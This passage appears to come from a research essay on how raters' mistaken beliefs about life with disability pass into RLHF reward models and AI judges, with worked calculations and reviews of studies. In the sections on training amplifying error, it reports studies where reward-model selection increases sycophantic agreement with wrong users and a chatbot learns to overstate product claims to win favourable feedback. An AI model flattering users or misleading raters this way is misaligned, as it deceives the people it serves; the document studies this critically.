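The gap of 0.15 between the groups is also an assumption. It falls between Peeters and Stiggelbout's averages for time trade-offs, 0.05 overall and 0.24 when patients valued their own health. With a gap of 0.05, outsiders would value life with the condition at 0.75, the same as the operation, and would split evenly between the answers.

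Whether the mistake reverses the majority also depends on the operation's risk. If the operation killed only 10 per cent of patients, most labels from both groups would favour it. If it killed 40 per cent, 88 per cent of insiders' labels and 62 per cent of outsiders' labels would favour living with the condition. In both cases the mistake would still change some labels, but the majority would stay the same.

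### Pooling insiders with outsiders

Suppose that insiders supply 5 per cent of the labels for this pair of answers. The share of all labels in favour of living with the condition is then

$$0.05 \times 0.622 + 0.95 \times 0.269 \approx 0.287$$

or about 29 per cent. The reward model doesn't know who gave which label, so it looks for the one gap between scores that predicts this share:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{0.287}{0.713} \approx -0.91$$

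The insiders have moved the gap only from −1.0 to −0.91. To reverse it, they would have to supply more than about 65 per cent of the labels. They need more than a bare majority because outsiders prefer the operation more strongly than insiders prefer living with the condition, so outsiders choose their preferred option more consistently. If every rater always chose the option they valued more, a bare majority of insiders would be enough.

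This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly. A real reward model has to score many thousands of responses with one network, so it may learn less of the outsiders' view than calculated, or apply that view to questions where no rater expressed it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied pooling in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of being preferred to the other possible responses. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer a response and very little on how much it matters to them.

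Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The information slightly annoys them, but it may decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. Including it does more good than harm on average, but most labels favor responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling does preserve that ranking under some conditions, for example when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response. Outsiders' pessimism about paralysis doesn't meet that condition, because it lowers the value they assign to only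 one of the two options.

A pooled reward model treats both majorities alike, even though the well-off students are right about themselves and the outsiders who favour the operation are wrong about somebody else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting hidden context by training a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The method might flag the woman's question if insiders had supplied a third of the labels, but if they had supplied none, there would be no disagreement between the groups to detect.

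A reward model that allows for several kinds of rater can do better than one designed for a single kind. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes work by Dumoulin and colleagues in which one rater liked short texts and another liked long ones. A model that treated the labels as coming from one person gave a wrong account of the raters' preferences, while a model that allowed for two people could recover both tastes. The data were artificial, and nobody had shown that the method works on larger problems. The method also doesn't settle which rater's taste the chatbot should follow.

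### Why more of the same raters don't help

With 100 labels on the operation, the share in favour of living with the condition would usually fall within about 9 percentage points of 29 per cent, and with 10,000 labels it would usually fall within 1 point. The extra labels make the developer more certain of the 29 per cent figure but don't bring the result any closer to the insiders' 62 per cent.

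*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the arithmetic for a different cause, the stress that raters may be under while they work. If a share *f* of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing a response has shifted by *δ*, the pooled probability shifts by *f* × *δ*, however many labels there are. In the operation example, 95 per cent of the labels come from raters whose probability is 35 points lower than the insiders', so the pooled probability is about 34 points lower.

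Raters who share an employer or a background may also make similar random errors. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift. These numbers are also illustrative, and no one has measured how strongly raters' errors are correlated in practice.

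Some common ways of cleaning labels would make the outsiders' mistake worse. If a developer asked five people from the same pool about the operation and kept only the majority's choice, the answer in favour of living with the condition would be preferred about 15 per cent of the time instead of 29 per cent. The reward model would then fit a gap of about −1.8, almost twice as large as before.

Checking raters against the majority has a similar problem, because it can't detect an error that most raters share. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) found that annotators' age and first language affected how they labelled Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers called 16.9 per cent of comments toxic, while other annotators called 11.8 per cent of the same comments toxic. The study had no true labels, so it measured each annotator's errors against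 the majority's verdict. In the operation example, outsiders would agree with the majority 73 per cent of the time and insiders only 38 per cent, so a developer who removed raters who often disagreed with the majority might remove the insiders first.

Research on AI judges can make the same assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes how to combine a small number of human labels with many more from an AI judge, and defines bias as any departure from human preferences. That definition suits a developer who wants to reproduce what human raters think. But if the raters are not paralyzed themselves and share a mistake about life with paralysis, an AI judge that was right about it would count as biased.

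Raters' shared tastes can also persist in a reward model no matter how much data it is trained on. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour conventional responses even among equally correct ones, and a perfectly estimated reward model can keep that preference. A taste for familiar wording differs from a belief about paralysis, but familiar wording about disability may express pity.

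### How training can enlarge the error

If the last step of RLHF finds the best possible balance between high scores and the penalty for moving away from the starting system, the result has an exact formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it in an equivalent form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained system gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*₀ is the same probability before this training. The reward model's score for the response is *r*, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the responses add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes *Z*:

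$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by a factor that depends on the gap between their scores and on the penalty. The weaker the penalty, the more a given gap changes the odds.

Suppose the system had only these two answers and at first gave each half the time. With a penalty strength of 0.5 and the pooled gap of −0.91, training would lower the odds of the answer for living with the condition to about 0.16 to 1, so the system would give that answer about 14 per cent of the time. With the insiders' gap of +0.5, the share would be 73 per cent.

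| Penalty strength | Answer for living with the condition, pooled labels | Same answer, insiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 56% |
| 1 | 29% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 88% |

These figures are illustrative too. At a strength of 1, the system gives each answer as often as the raters chose it. Below 1, it exaggerates the raters' preference, whether that preference is right or wrong.

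The result also depends on how the system answered before training. If it had given the answer for living with the condition 90 per cent of the time, it would still do so 59 per cent of the time after training at a strength of 0.5.

Half of the labels might have nothing to do with the value of the woman's life, for example because those raters chose by layout. If those labels split evenly, they would weaken the mistake but not reverse it. The fitted gap would shrink to −0.43, and the final share would be about 30 per cent instead of 14 per cent.

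Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the system write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Even a tiny difference in scores could then have a large effect. If every answer favouring surgery scored slightly higher than every answer favouring living with the condition, an answer favouring living with the condition would be kept only when all the drafts did so. With four drafts, each equally likely to favour either option, that would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

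Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of selection on sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. They had a model answer factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, writing 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as their analysis predicts. Which kind of reply scores higher can therefore predict how selection changes the answers, but they didn't trace the difference in scores to particular raters' mistakes.

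Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, followed a known bias from the labels to the trained system. They added a signature to each response in an existing dataset, then simulated 60 raters who tended to favour responses signed with a woman's name. Before training, the chat system signed with a woman's name about half the time. After they trained it directly on the simulated raters' labels, without a separate reward model, it did so 96 per cent of the time. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real raters do not, and a name is much easier to learn than a bleak assumption about someone's life. The experiment shows how far a shared bias can spread under those conditions, but not how far outsiders' pessimism spreads in practice.

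Mistaken forecasts can also pass into a trained system. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a shopper who asked a chatbot about three products and gave feedback before learning whether the chosen one met its needs. As the chatbot was trained on this feedback, the shopper's satisfaction rose but the benefit from its purchases fell, until the shopper did worse than if it had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as overstating a television's resolution. When the shopper saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

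In that study the chatbot caused the wrong forecasts, whereas outsiders have theirs before they read an answer. Simulated outcomes would remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead raters about the operation, but they would not help if the simulation of the woman's later life were as pessimistic as the raters' forecasts.

### Telling a mistake from a different value

An outsider who favours the operation may have misjudged how paralysis feels or may just care more about walking, and the label is the same either way. Many combinations of fact and error would produce the outsiders' labels in the example:

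| What the woman's interests really favour | Raters' shared mistake | Difference that drives the labels | Labels for living with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with it, by 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
| The operation, by 1.0 | None | −1.0 | 27% |
| The operation, by 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

In the last row, the raters overestimate quality of life with paralysis, so the operation is an even better choice than they think. More labels from the same people would not help a developer work out which row is correct.

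Ferrara and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a dataset records who gave each label, and the raters judged enough pairs in common, researchers can work out how biased each rater is compared with the others. The bias they all share remains unknown, because raising everyone's bias and lowering the true score by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. For the operation, such records could show that insiders and outsiders are 1.5 points apart, but not which group is right. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of a starting point for the correction a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

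The researchers' method let the developer name a feature and assume that the original system produced it at an acceptable rate. It removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift that the simulated raters' biases had caused. A method designed for disagreement between groups of raters removed only 4 to 18 per cent, because the groups mostly shared the bias. With real annotators, who favoured longer answers, the researchers' method removed about half of the extra length, but longer answers are sometimes better, so it is unclear how much it should have removed. The method also works only for features that a program can detect. A program can count words or find a woman's name, but it can't as easily detect whether an answer assumes that her life will be miserable.

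The problem also arises when preferences are inferred from behaviour other than labelling. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of what people want and how they turn their wants into actions, including any errors they make. They show that any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given suitable errors. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the theory that a person wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always chooses badly, is about as simple as the theory that she wants what she seems to want.

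Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating what people want from their mistakes requires assumptions about one or the other, which behaviour alone can't supply. They don't think the task is hopeless, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, presumably because they share such assumptions. A developer might assume, for example, that paralysed people mostly report their moods accurately. The evidence for that comes from studies of patients, and collecting more labels from outsiders couldn't replace it.

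*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible situations produce identical data but call for different actions, any method that uses only those data will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements of what a person wants, experiments, or well-founded assumptions can distinguish the two situations.

One such assumption is that people have a particular goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods from economics and AI, describes a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and used their choice of serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Asking raters to predict how paralysed people rate their own lives works in a similar way, because the answer doesn't depend on the rater's own priorities. Varying the risk of the operation would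 be less informative. Outsiders would change their minds at a risk of about 35 per cent, which would confirm that they value life with paralysis at 0.65 without showing why.

A label may also reflect a preference that the rater made up on the spot, rather than a mistake or a value. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should distinguish such labels from real disagreement before choosing how to combine labels.

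A developer who knew what raters wrongly believed could in principle correct for the error. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what people believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback, and work out when this removes the ambiguity about their values. Applying the idea to beliefs about other people's lives would require estimating the error separately for each condition, since it may run in opposite directions for paralysis and depression. In the operation example, where the size of the mistake is assumed, adding 1.5 points to the outsiders' scores would correct them.

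## What tests of reward models and AI judges show

If outsiders' mistakes pass into reward models, the scores that existing models give should reflect those mistakes. Nobody appears to have checked the scores against disabled people's own reports of their lives. Researchers have tested reward models for stereotypes and opinions, and have compared chat models' judgments about lives with human judgments.

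### Stereotypes in reward models

For *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle tested seven open reward models. One test used BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes involving disability, age, race, gender and other traits. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is whether the Muslim or the Christian probably planted the bomb, or whether there is no way to know. In one version the Christian confesses, and in the other nothing points to either man. Elle had each reward model score all three answers and treated the highest-scoring one as its choice.

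Overall accuracy varied widely, but both strong and weak models were less accurate on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the models underrate life with a disability. A model can answer wrongly by choosing the stereotype, or by choosing "no way to know" when the story gives the answer. One of the seven models never chose "no way to know", while two others tended to choose it. The questions are also about what people did in a short story, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still greatly underrate life with paralysis.

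Elle also tested whether a prompt could bring a reward model closer to a group's opinions. The prompts described a member of the group, instructed the model to answer as one, or included a survey question with a member's answer. The effects were small (between 0.06 and 0.15, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small), and most models matched the group better without the prompt. If the same is true of disability, instructing a reward model to judge from a wheelchair user's perspective probably won't help.

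Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models to see whether those that do well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, are also less biased. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on questions about safety and ethics (a correlation of 0.80) and to show fewer stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). They showed no fewer gender stereotypes, and possibly more (−0.37).

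The bias tests cover race, religion, gender and profession, but not disability. Leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and profession, and these tendencies could cancel out to an average near zero. A disability test that reports only a single score could likewise hide that a model underestimates quality of life with paralysis and overestimates it with depression.

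Another of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests comes closer to affective forecasting. It uses pairs of scenarios from Hendrycks and colleagues, which crowd workers had ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, so a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with those workers. Five leading reward models scored the more pleasant scenario higher in only 42 to 59 per cent of the standard pairs (guessing would achieve 50). When they changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, the range rose to between 69 and 79 per cent. A reward model may therefore be able to rank events by pleasantness but not do so when it scores advice about an operation.

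### What a reward model inherits

A reward model's bias may come from the language model it was built from rather than from its raters. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of that learning remains in the reward model.

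Researchers had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The original language models differed in the same way before they were trained to predict preferences.

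Reward models from different developers could differ for many reasons, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same labels and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In a second dataset, more pairs narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 to close most of it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

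If a reward model gives a high score to an answer that treats the paralysed woman's future as hopeless, it may have learned that view from its raters. But the language model it was built on could also have learned it from novels, news stories and charity appeals, most of them by people who have never been paralysed. In that case, replacing every rater with someone who has been paralysed might remove only part of the error.

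Raters could still be partly responsible, since outsiders who share the bleak view would have little reason to choose answers that contradict it, and their labels would leave it in place. A language model trained on thousands of paralysed people's own accounts might instead give the reward model a more accurate view of their lives than the raters have, and the raters' labels could then make that view less accurate.

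The figure of 100,000 pairs may be too low for beliefs about disability. It comes from general preference data and two broad kinds of value, whereas only a small share of a typical dataset is likely to concern life with any one condition. But the experiment didn't test beliefs about illness, and one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever are very different from advice about surgery. It shows that the starting model can matter, but not how much it matters for beliefs about illness or disability.

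### GPT-5.4 chooses between lives

An AI judge's labels can depend directly on what it has learned about illness and disability. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with those of Americans who read the same pairs of life stories.

Each story describes a whole life in a few paragraphs, including the person's work, family, income and death. The researchers started with 28 stories and varied the details at random to make 21,270 pairs. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and income could be up to a third above or below the usual level for the job. In a quarter of the pairs, one story had an added sentence saying that the person had been in good health before any final illness. A sentence about hardship at work appeared equally often. Participants chose which of the two lives they would prefer for themselves.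 The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 faced the same choices twice, first answering immediately and then answering after reasoning.

Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, roughly 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and 68 per cent when it reasoned first (0.36). One reason is that GPT-5.4 was more consistent than people, who repeated their choice only 74 per cent of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. After allowing for this inconsistency and for real differences in taste, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly preferred in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned first. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

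GPT-5.4 appeared to give health much more weight than people did. The sentence about good health affected its choices 4.7 times as much as people's when it answered immediately, and 3.6 times as much when it reasoned first. Its response to income also differed somewhat from people's, but relative to income, it still gave good health about four times the weight that people did. This resembles the tendency of people who don't have an illness to overestimate how much it worsens the lives of those who do.

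However, the estimate for people is too imprecise to support that conclusion. If the best estimate of people's response is set to 1, the margin of error runs from about −1.7 to 3.7, so people may have given good health no weight, or as much as GPT-5.4 gave it when it reasoned. The researchers consider the human data on good health too noisy for a useful comparison. They had better data on the value of a longer life, measured in income, and GPT-5.4's immediate answers on that question came within 50 per cent of people's.

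Closer agreement with participants wouldn't show that the models were right, because participants were imagining other lives as their own and may have misjudged illness themselves. Abdel Haq and colleagues caution that they can't yet tell whether language models recover what people want or repeat biases that look like preferences. They recommend tests in settings where researchers already know how people go wrong. Life on dialysis would be a good test case, because researchers know how much healthy people misjudge it.

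Telling GPT-5.4 a participant's age, sex, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its match with people's preferences. The order of the stories also affected its immediate choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. A developer using such a model as a judge can cancel this order effect by presenting each pair in both orders, but no similar method would correct a mistaken belief about illness.

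### Predictions of life satisfaction

Comparing AI predictions with people's reports about their own lives is a more direct test. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) did this with World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four language models received facts about each person, such as income, health and employment, and predicted how satisfied that person was with life.

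People in poor health were less satisfied than healthy people with otherwise similar lives, and unemployed people were less satisfied than full-time workers. All four models overestimated both differences. Healthy people made the same kind of error when they imagined life on dialysis. The models also gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had, which strongly predicted satisfaction in the survey. If these errors extend to disability, an AI judge might give too much weight to whether the paralysed woman can walk and too little to whether she can decide how to spend her day.

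This is the best evidence that language models share something like the outsiders' mistake, but self-rated poor health is not the same as disability. The result also concerns the gap between ill and healthy people, so it doesn't establish that the models' predictions for ill people were too low on average. The models were often wrong in other ways too. Their average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula fitted to part of the same survey. The largest errors were for the people who were least satisfied.

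Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely too much on similarities in wording. To test this, they invented pairs of factors, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and gave the models fake research linking one to high satisfaction and the other to low. They then tested the models on phrases that lay between the two in meaning, which the fake research had not mentioned. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly from one end to the other. A model that works this way might predict misery for a paralysed person partly because "paralysed" often appears near words like "tragedy".

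Newer models still make errors. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six of them predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries. Actual life satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models predicted a rise of 0.24 to 0.28. They did worse at predicting how much people with similar incomes differ. The spread of their predictions was 24 to 60 per cent narrower than the real spread. The study concentrates on income, so it doesn't show whether newer models still exaggerate the effect of poor health.

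An AI judge that estimates average satisfaction correctly can still misjudge answers if it underestimates how much people vary. Suppose people with a certain injury have an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10, but one in five is at 3 or below. A judge that estimates everyone to be near 7 will favour the answer that suits a contented person, even when the person asking has said she is desperate.

Language models can also be too uniform in their advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 doctors and 12 language models. In one, the choice was between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily and letting the patient leave. In 24 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option. When the researchers put each case to each model ten times, 11 of the 12 models typically gave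 the same recommendation every time, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided doctors.

If a developer used one such model as the only judge, the reward model would learn to favor some answers with more certainty than doctors have. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labels that split 55 to 45 produce a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, while a judge that chooses the same answer nine times out of ten produces a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Using several different judges might restore some of the disagreement, because the 12 models had varied priorities, most of them within the range found among the doctors. But Chandak and colleagues did not ask patients, so their comparison can't show whether the doctors or the models were closer to what patients wanted.

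### Cheerful models

Other studies have found that language models are far too positive about disability. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as a disabled person, such as someone who is blind or has cerebral palsy, and compared the results with about 1,250 posts by disabled people on the discussion site Reddit. A program that rates the tone of a text classed between 96 and 99.7 per cent of the AI posts as positive, but 53 per cent of the real posts as negative. Another program found signs of depression in 47 per cent of the real posts and in no more than about 4 per cent of any model's. The AI posts were full of pride, gratitude and community, while the real ones more often mentioned pain, jobs and money.

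The real posts are a poor guide to how disabled people feel in general, because people often go to such forums when they need help and about a sixth of the posts came from a forum on depression. But the models' posts were almost all positive, even when the prompt was to write as someone with depression. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models uniformly portray disabled lives as bleak.

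The same models also wrote posts as "a person", without mentioning disability. Those posts used more words associated with joy and fewer associated with sadness than the posts by imaginary disabled people, and included more about careers and entertainment. Bombieri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models filled in questionnaires as disabled people and reported lower life satisfaction. The lower figure may be accurate, since household surveys show a lasting drop in life satisfaction after a disability begins. Still, a model may write cheerfully as a disabled person but give the same person a lower life satisfaction score.

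The researchers suspect that the models' positive tone comes from RLHF and other safety training, which discourage negative remarks about disabled people, and that the more negative associations come from text on the web. They didn't test either explanation. If they are right, raters may have taught the models to sound positive about disability without changing what the models predict about disabled people's lives. A reward model could then favour an answer that praises the paralysed woman's courage but still implies that she has little to look forward to.

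A study reported in Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) found that AI-written stories tended to present people with intellectual disabilities as an inspiration to others, but often contained negative views of them and hesitation about including them.

Language models may be slightly more negative when they answer questions about disability. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) put 234 ordinary questions to 21 models, then asked each question again about people with nine types of disability. For example, one question was how parents can support their children's education, and a second version asked about children with impaired vision. Depending on the model, between 50 and 62 per cent of the answers about disability scored at least 5 per cent lower for positive tone. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest,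 because random variation alone would make close to half of the answers score lower. The scoring may also count the name of a condition as a negative word, which would lower the score further.

The factual mistakes are more worrying. One model recommended hearing aids to people with impaired vision and braille to people with impaired hearing. A rater who knew little about either condition could miss such errors.

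Language models sometimes predict stronger feelings about good events than about equally large bad ones. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally strongly. One model rated the larger gains at almost +50 but the larger losses at only about −25. An earlier test found the same imbalance in a language model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that raters are not the only cause.

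When two of the models rated all the amounts together, the imbalance disappeared in one and slightly reversed in the other. Jurors' ratings of lung disease also changed a great deal when they saw several cases at once. An AI judge's rating of a condition could therefore depend on whether the developer presents cases one at a time or together. However, losing £12 is not much like losing the use of one's legs, and the prompts asked how the outcome would feel to the model, not to a user.

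### A test that would separate the explanations

These studies leave open at least three possibilities: outsiders' labels may teach reward models a bleak view of some conditions, the models may inherit that view from pretraining, or both. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities, but it would need to start with what people with those conditions report about their own lives.

Researchers would first record the moods and life satisfaction of people with several conditions, as Riis and colleagues did for dialysis, and try to get those who declined to take part to fill in at least a short questionnaire. The conditions should include paralysis, where outsiders are probably too pessimistic, and severe depression, where they may be too optimistic. If outsiders were too pessimistic about every condition tested, a reward model that simply favoured cheerful answers would appear well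 informed.

Insiders and outsiders of similar age and education would then label the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair would be alike, except that one would describe life with the condition as people who have it report it, and the other would make that life sound better or worse.

The closer insiders' and outsiders' answers are, the more labels are needed to detect a difference between them. If 62 per cent of insiders and 27 per cent of outsiders chose the accurate answer, as in the invented example of the operation, about 30 independent labels from each group would usually be enough. If 50 and 45 per cent did, it would take about 1,600 from each. Labels from the same rater are not fully independent, so more would be needed if raters gave several each.

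Finally, the researchers would train two reward models from the same language model, with the same settings and the same general preference data. One would also learn from the insiders' labels and the other from the outsiders'. Both would score new pairs, including some about conditions that were missing from the training data. Before this training, the researchers would check which answers the language model itself found more probable, much as Christian and colleagues did with single words. For questions about paralysis, the explanations predict different results:

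| Source of the bleak view | Language model before training | Reward model with insiders' labels | Reward model with outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | No preference for bleak answers | Favours accurate answers | Favours bleak answers |
| Pretraining | Favours bleak answers | Still favours bleak answers | Favours them about as much |
| Both | Favours bleak answers | Favours them less, or not at all | Favours them at least as much as before |
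| Neither | No preference for bleak answers | No preference for bleak answers | No preference for bleak answers |

Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Building a second pair of reward models on a different language model would show whether the result depends on the language model used. Training another reward model on labels from outsiders who had first read the insiders' reports would help separate mistakes from differences in values.

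Varying the number of insiders' labels, for example from 1,000 to 10,000, would also be useful. A developer could afford to collect labels for many conditions if 1,000 were enough to correct the scores. If even 10,000 made little difference, the developer would have to start from a better language model or change what the model learns in pretraining.

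## Ways to help outside raters predict better

A developer who can't recruit enough paralysed raters could try to help its other raters predict quality of life with paralysis more accurately. Researchers have tried giving people short exercises, having them imagine or ask for the other person's view, showing them reports from people who have experienced the outcome, and having them rate after the outcome is known. Only the last appears to have been tested in AI training, and not on questions about illness or disability.

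In the invented example of the operation, outsiders valued life with the condition at 0.65, insiders valued it at 0.80, and the operation was worth 0.75. A remedy that closed half the gap between outsiders and insiders would raise the outsiders' value to 0.725, and the share of their labels in favour of living with the condition would rise from 27 to 44 per cent. For most of their labels to favour living with the condition, the remedy would have to close more than two thirds of the gap.

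### Exercises about adaptation and ordinary life

Some exercises focus people's attention on the parts of life that a disability would not affect, and others on how feelings change over time. Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) tried both in *Disability and Sunshine*. Similar exercises had led football fans to predict that a win or a loss would affect their happiness less. But according to *Sawang-sinawang* (Hikmiah and Rahajeng, 2020), thinking about the rest of life did not significantly change the 2005 participants' predictions about disability.

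Hikmiah and Rahajeng adapted three of the tasks for 196 Indonesian students without disabilities. The students imagined that a sudden accident had left them permanently disabled, did one of the tasks, and rated their quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

| Task | Average rating |
|---|---|
| List three parts of life that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better | 49.9 |
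| Rate how disability would change eight ordinary activities, such as paying bills or sitting in traffic | 45.0 |
| List the five activities that took the most time yesterday, and rate how disability would change each | 39.6 |

The difference between the highest and lowest averages was larger than chance would explain. But every student did one of the tasks, so the study can't show that any task helped. Thinking about yesterday's activities may have lowered the ratings by reminding students of things they could no longer do. The first task also required students to give three improvements, which may have led them to think the researchers wanted a favourable answer.

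Exercises about adaptation have done better, both in the 2005 experiments and in later ones. Brazier and colleagues describe a study by Damschroder and colleagues in which people considered how well they cope with bad events in general and how they would cope with paraplegia. The exercise raised the value they placed on life with paraplegia, whether the paralysis was new or long-standing. In a study by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, members of the public valued three states of rheumatoid arthritis, listened to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted, and then valued the states again. They gave higher values the second time, and younger and healthier people were the most likely to do so. Since the same people answered twice, some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the recordings were meant to do.

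Raters may need new information as well as time to think. Stein and colleagues had 15 people value 41 health states five times over six months. During that period, the participants also had a group discussion, which didn't mention adaptation or patients' own values. The discussion made no significant difference, though a study this small could have missed a modest one.

Brazier and colleagues also cite a review of 14 attempts to inform the public published in 2009 or earlier. They conclude that such methods can bring the public's values closer to patients', but that it is hard to prove the public was better informed. For example, an exercise that made people more cheerful about every condition would also bring their values for paralysis closer to patients'. A better test would add severe depression, which outsiders may already take too lightly, and check that ratings rose for paralysis and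 fell for depression.

In a rating task, the rater might spend a few minutes writing about an old setback and how his feelings about it changed, then compare the two answers about the operation. To decide which conditions call for the exercise, the developer would have to know how well people adapt to each one, and could simply tell the rater that instead.

### Imagining the woman's view, or asking for it

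Telling raters to put themselves in the other person's place may not help them predict better. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments in which people tried to read emotions from faces, spot lies and fake smiles, or predict the preferences of a partner or a stranger. Instructions to take the other person's perspective produced no consistent improvement in accuracy. In the experiments on preferences and opinions, the pooled effect on the number of correct predictions was −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.20. The paper also includes a survey in which 336 online workers each read about one of eight tests of understanding other people. About two thirds predicted that the instructions would improve accuracy.

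People who took the other person's perspective relied somewhat less on their own opinions. That helps only if what they rely on instead is more accurate. Couples often agree, so a person's own opinion can be a good guide to their partner's.

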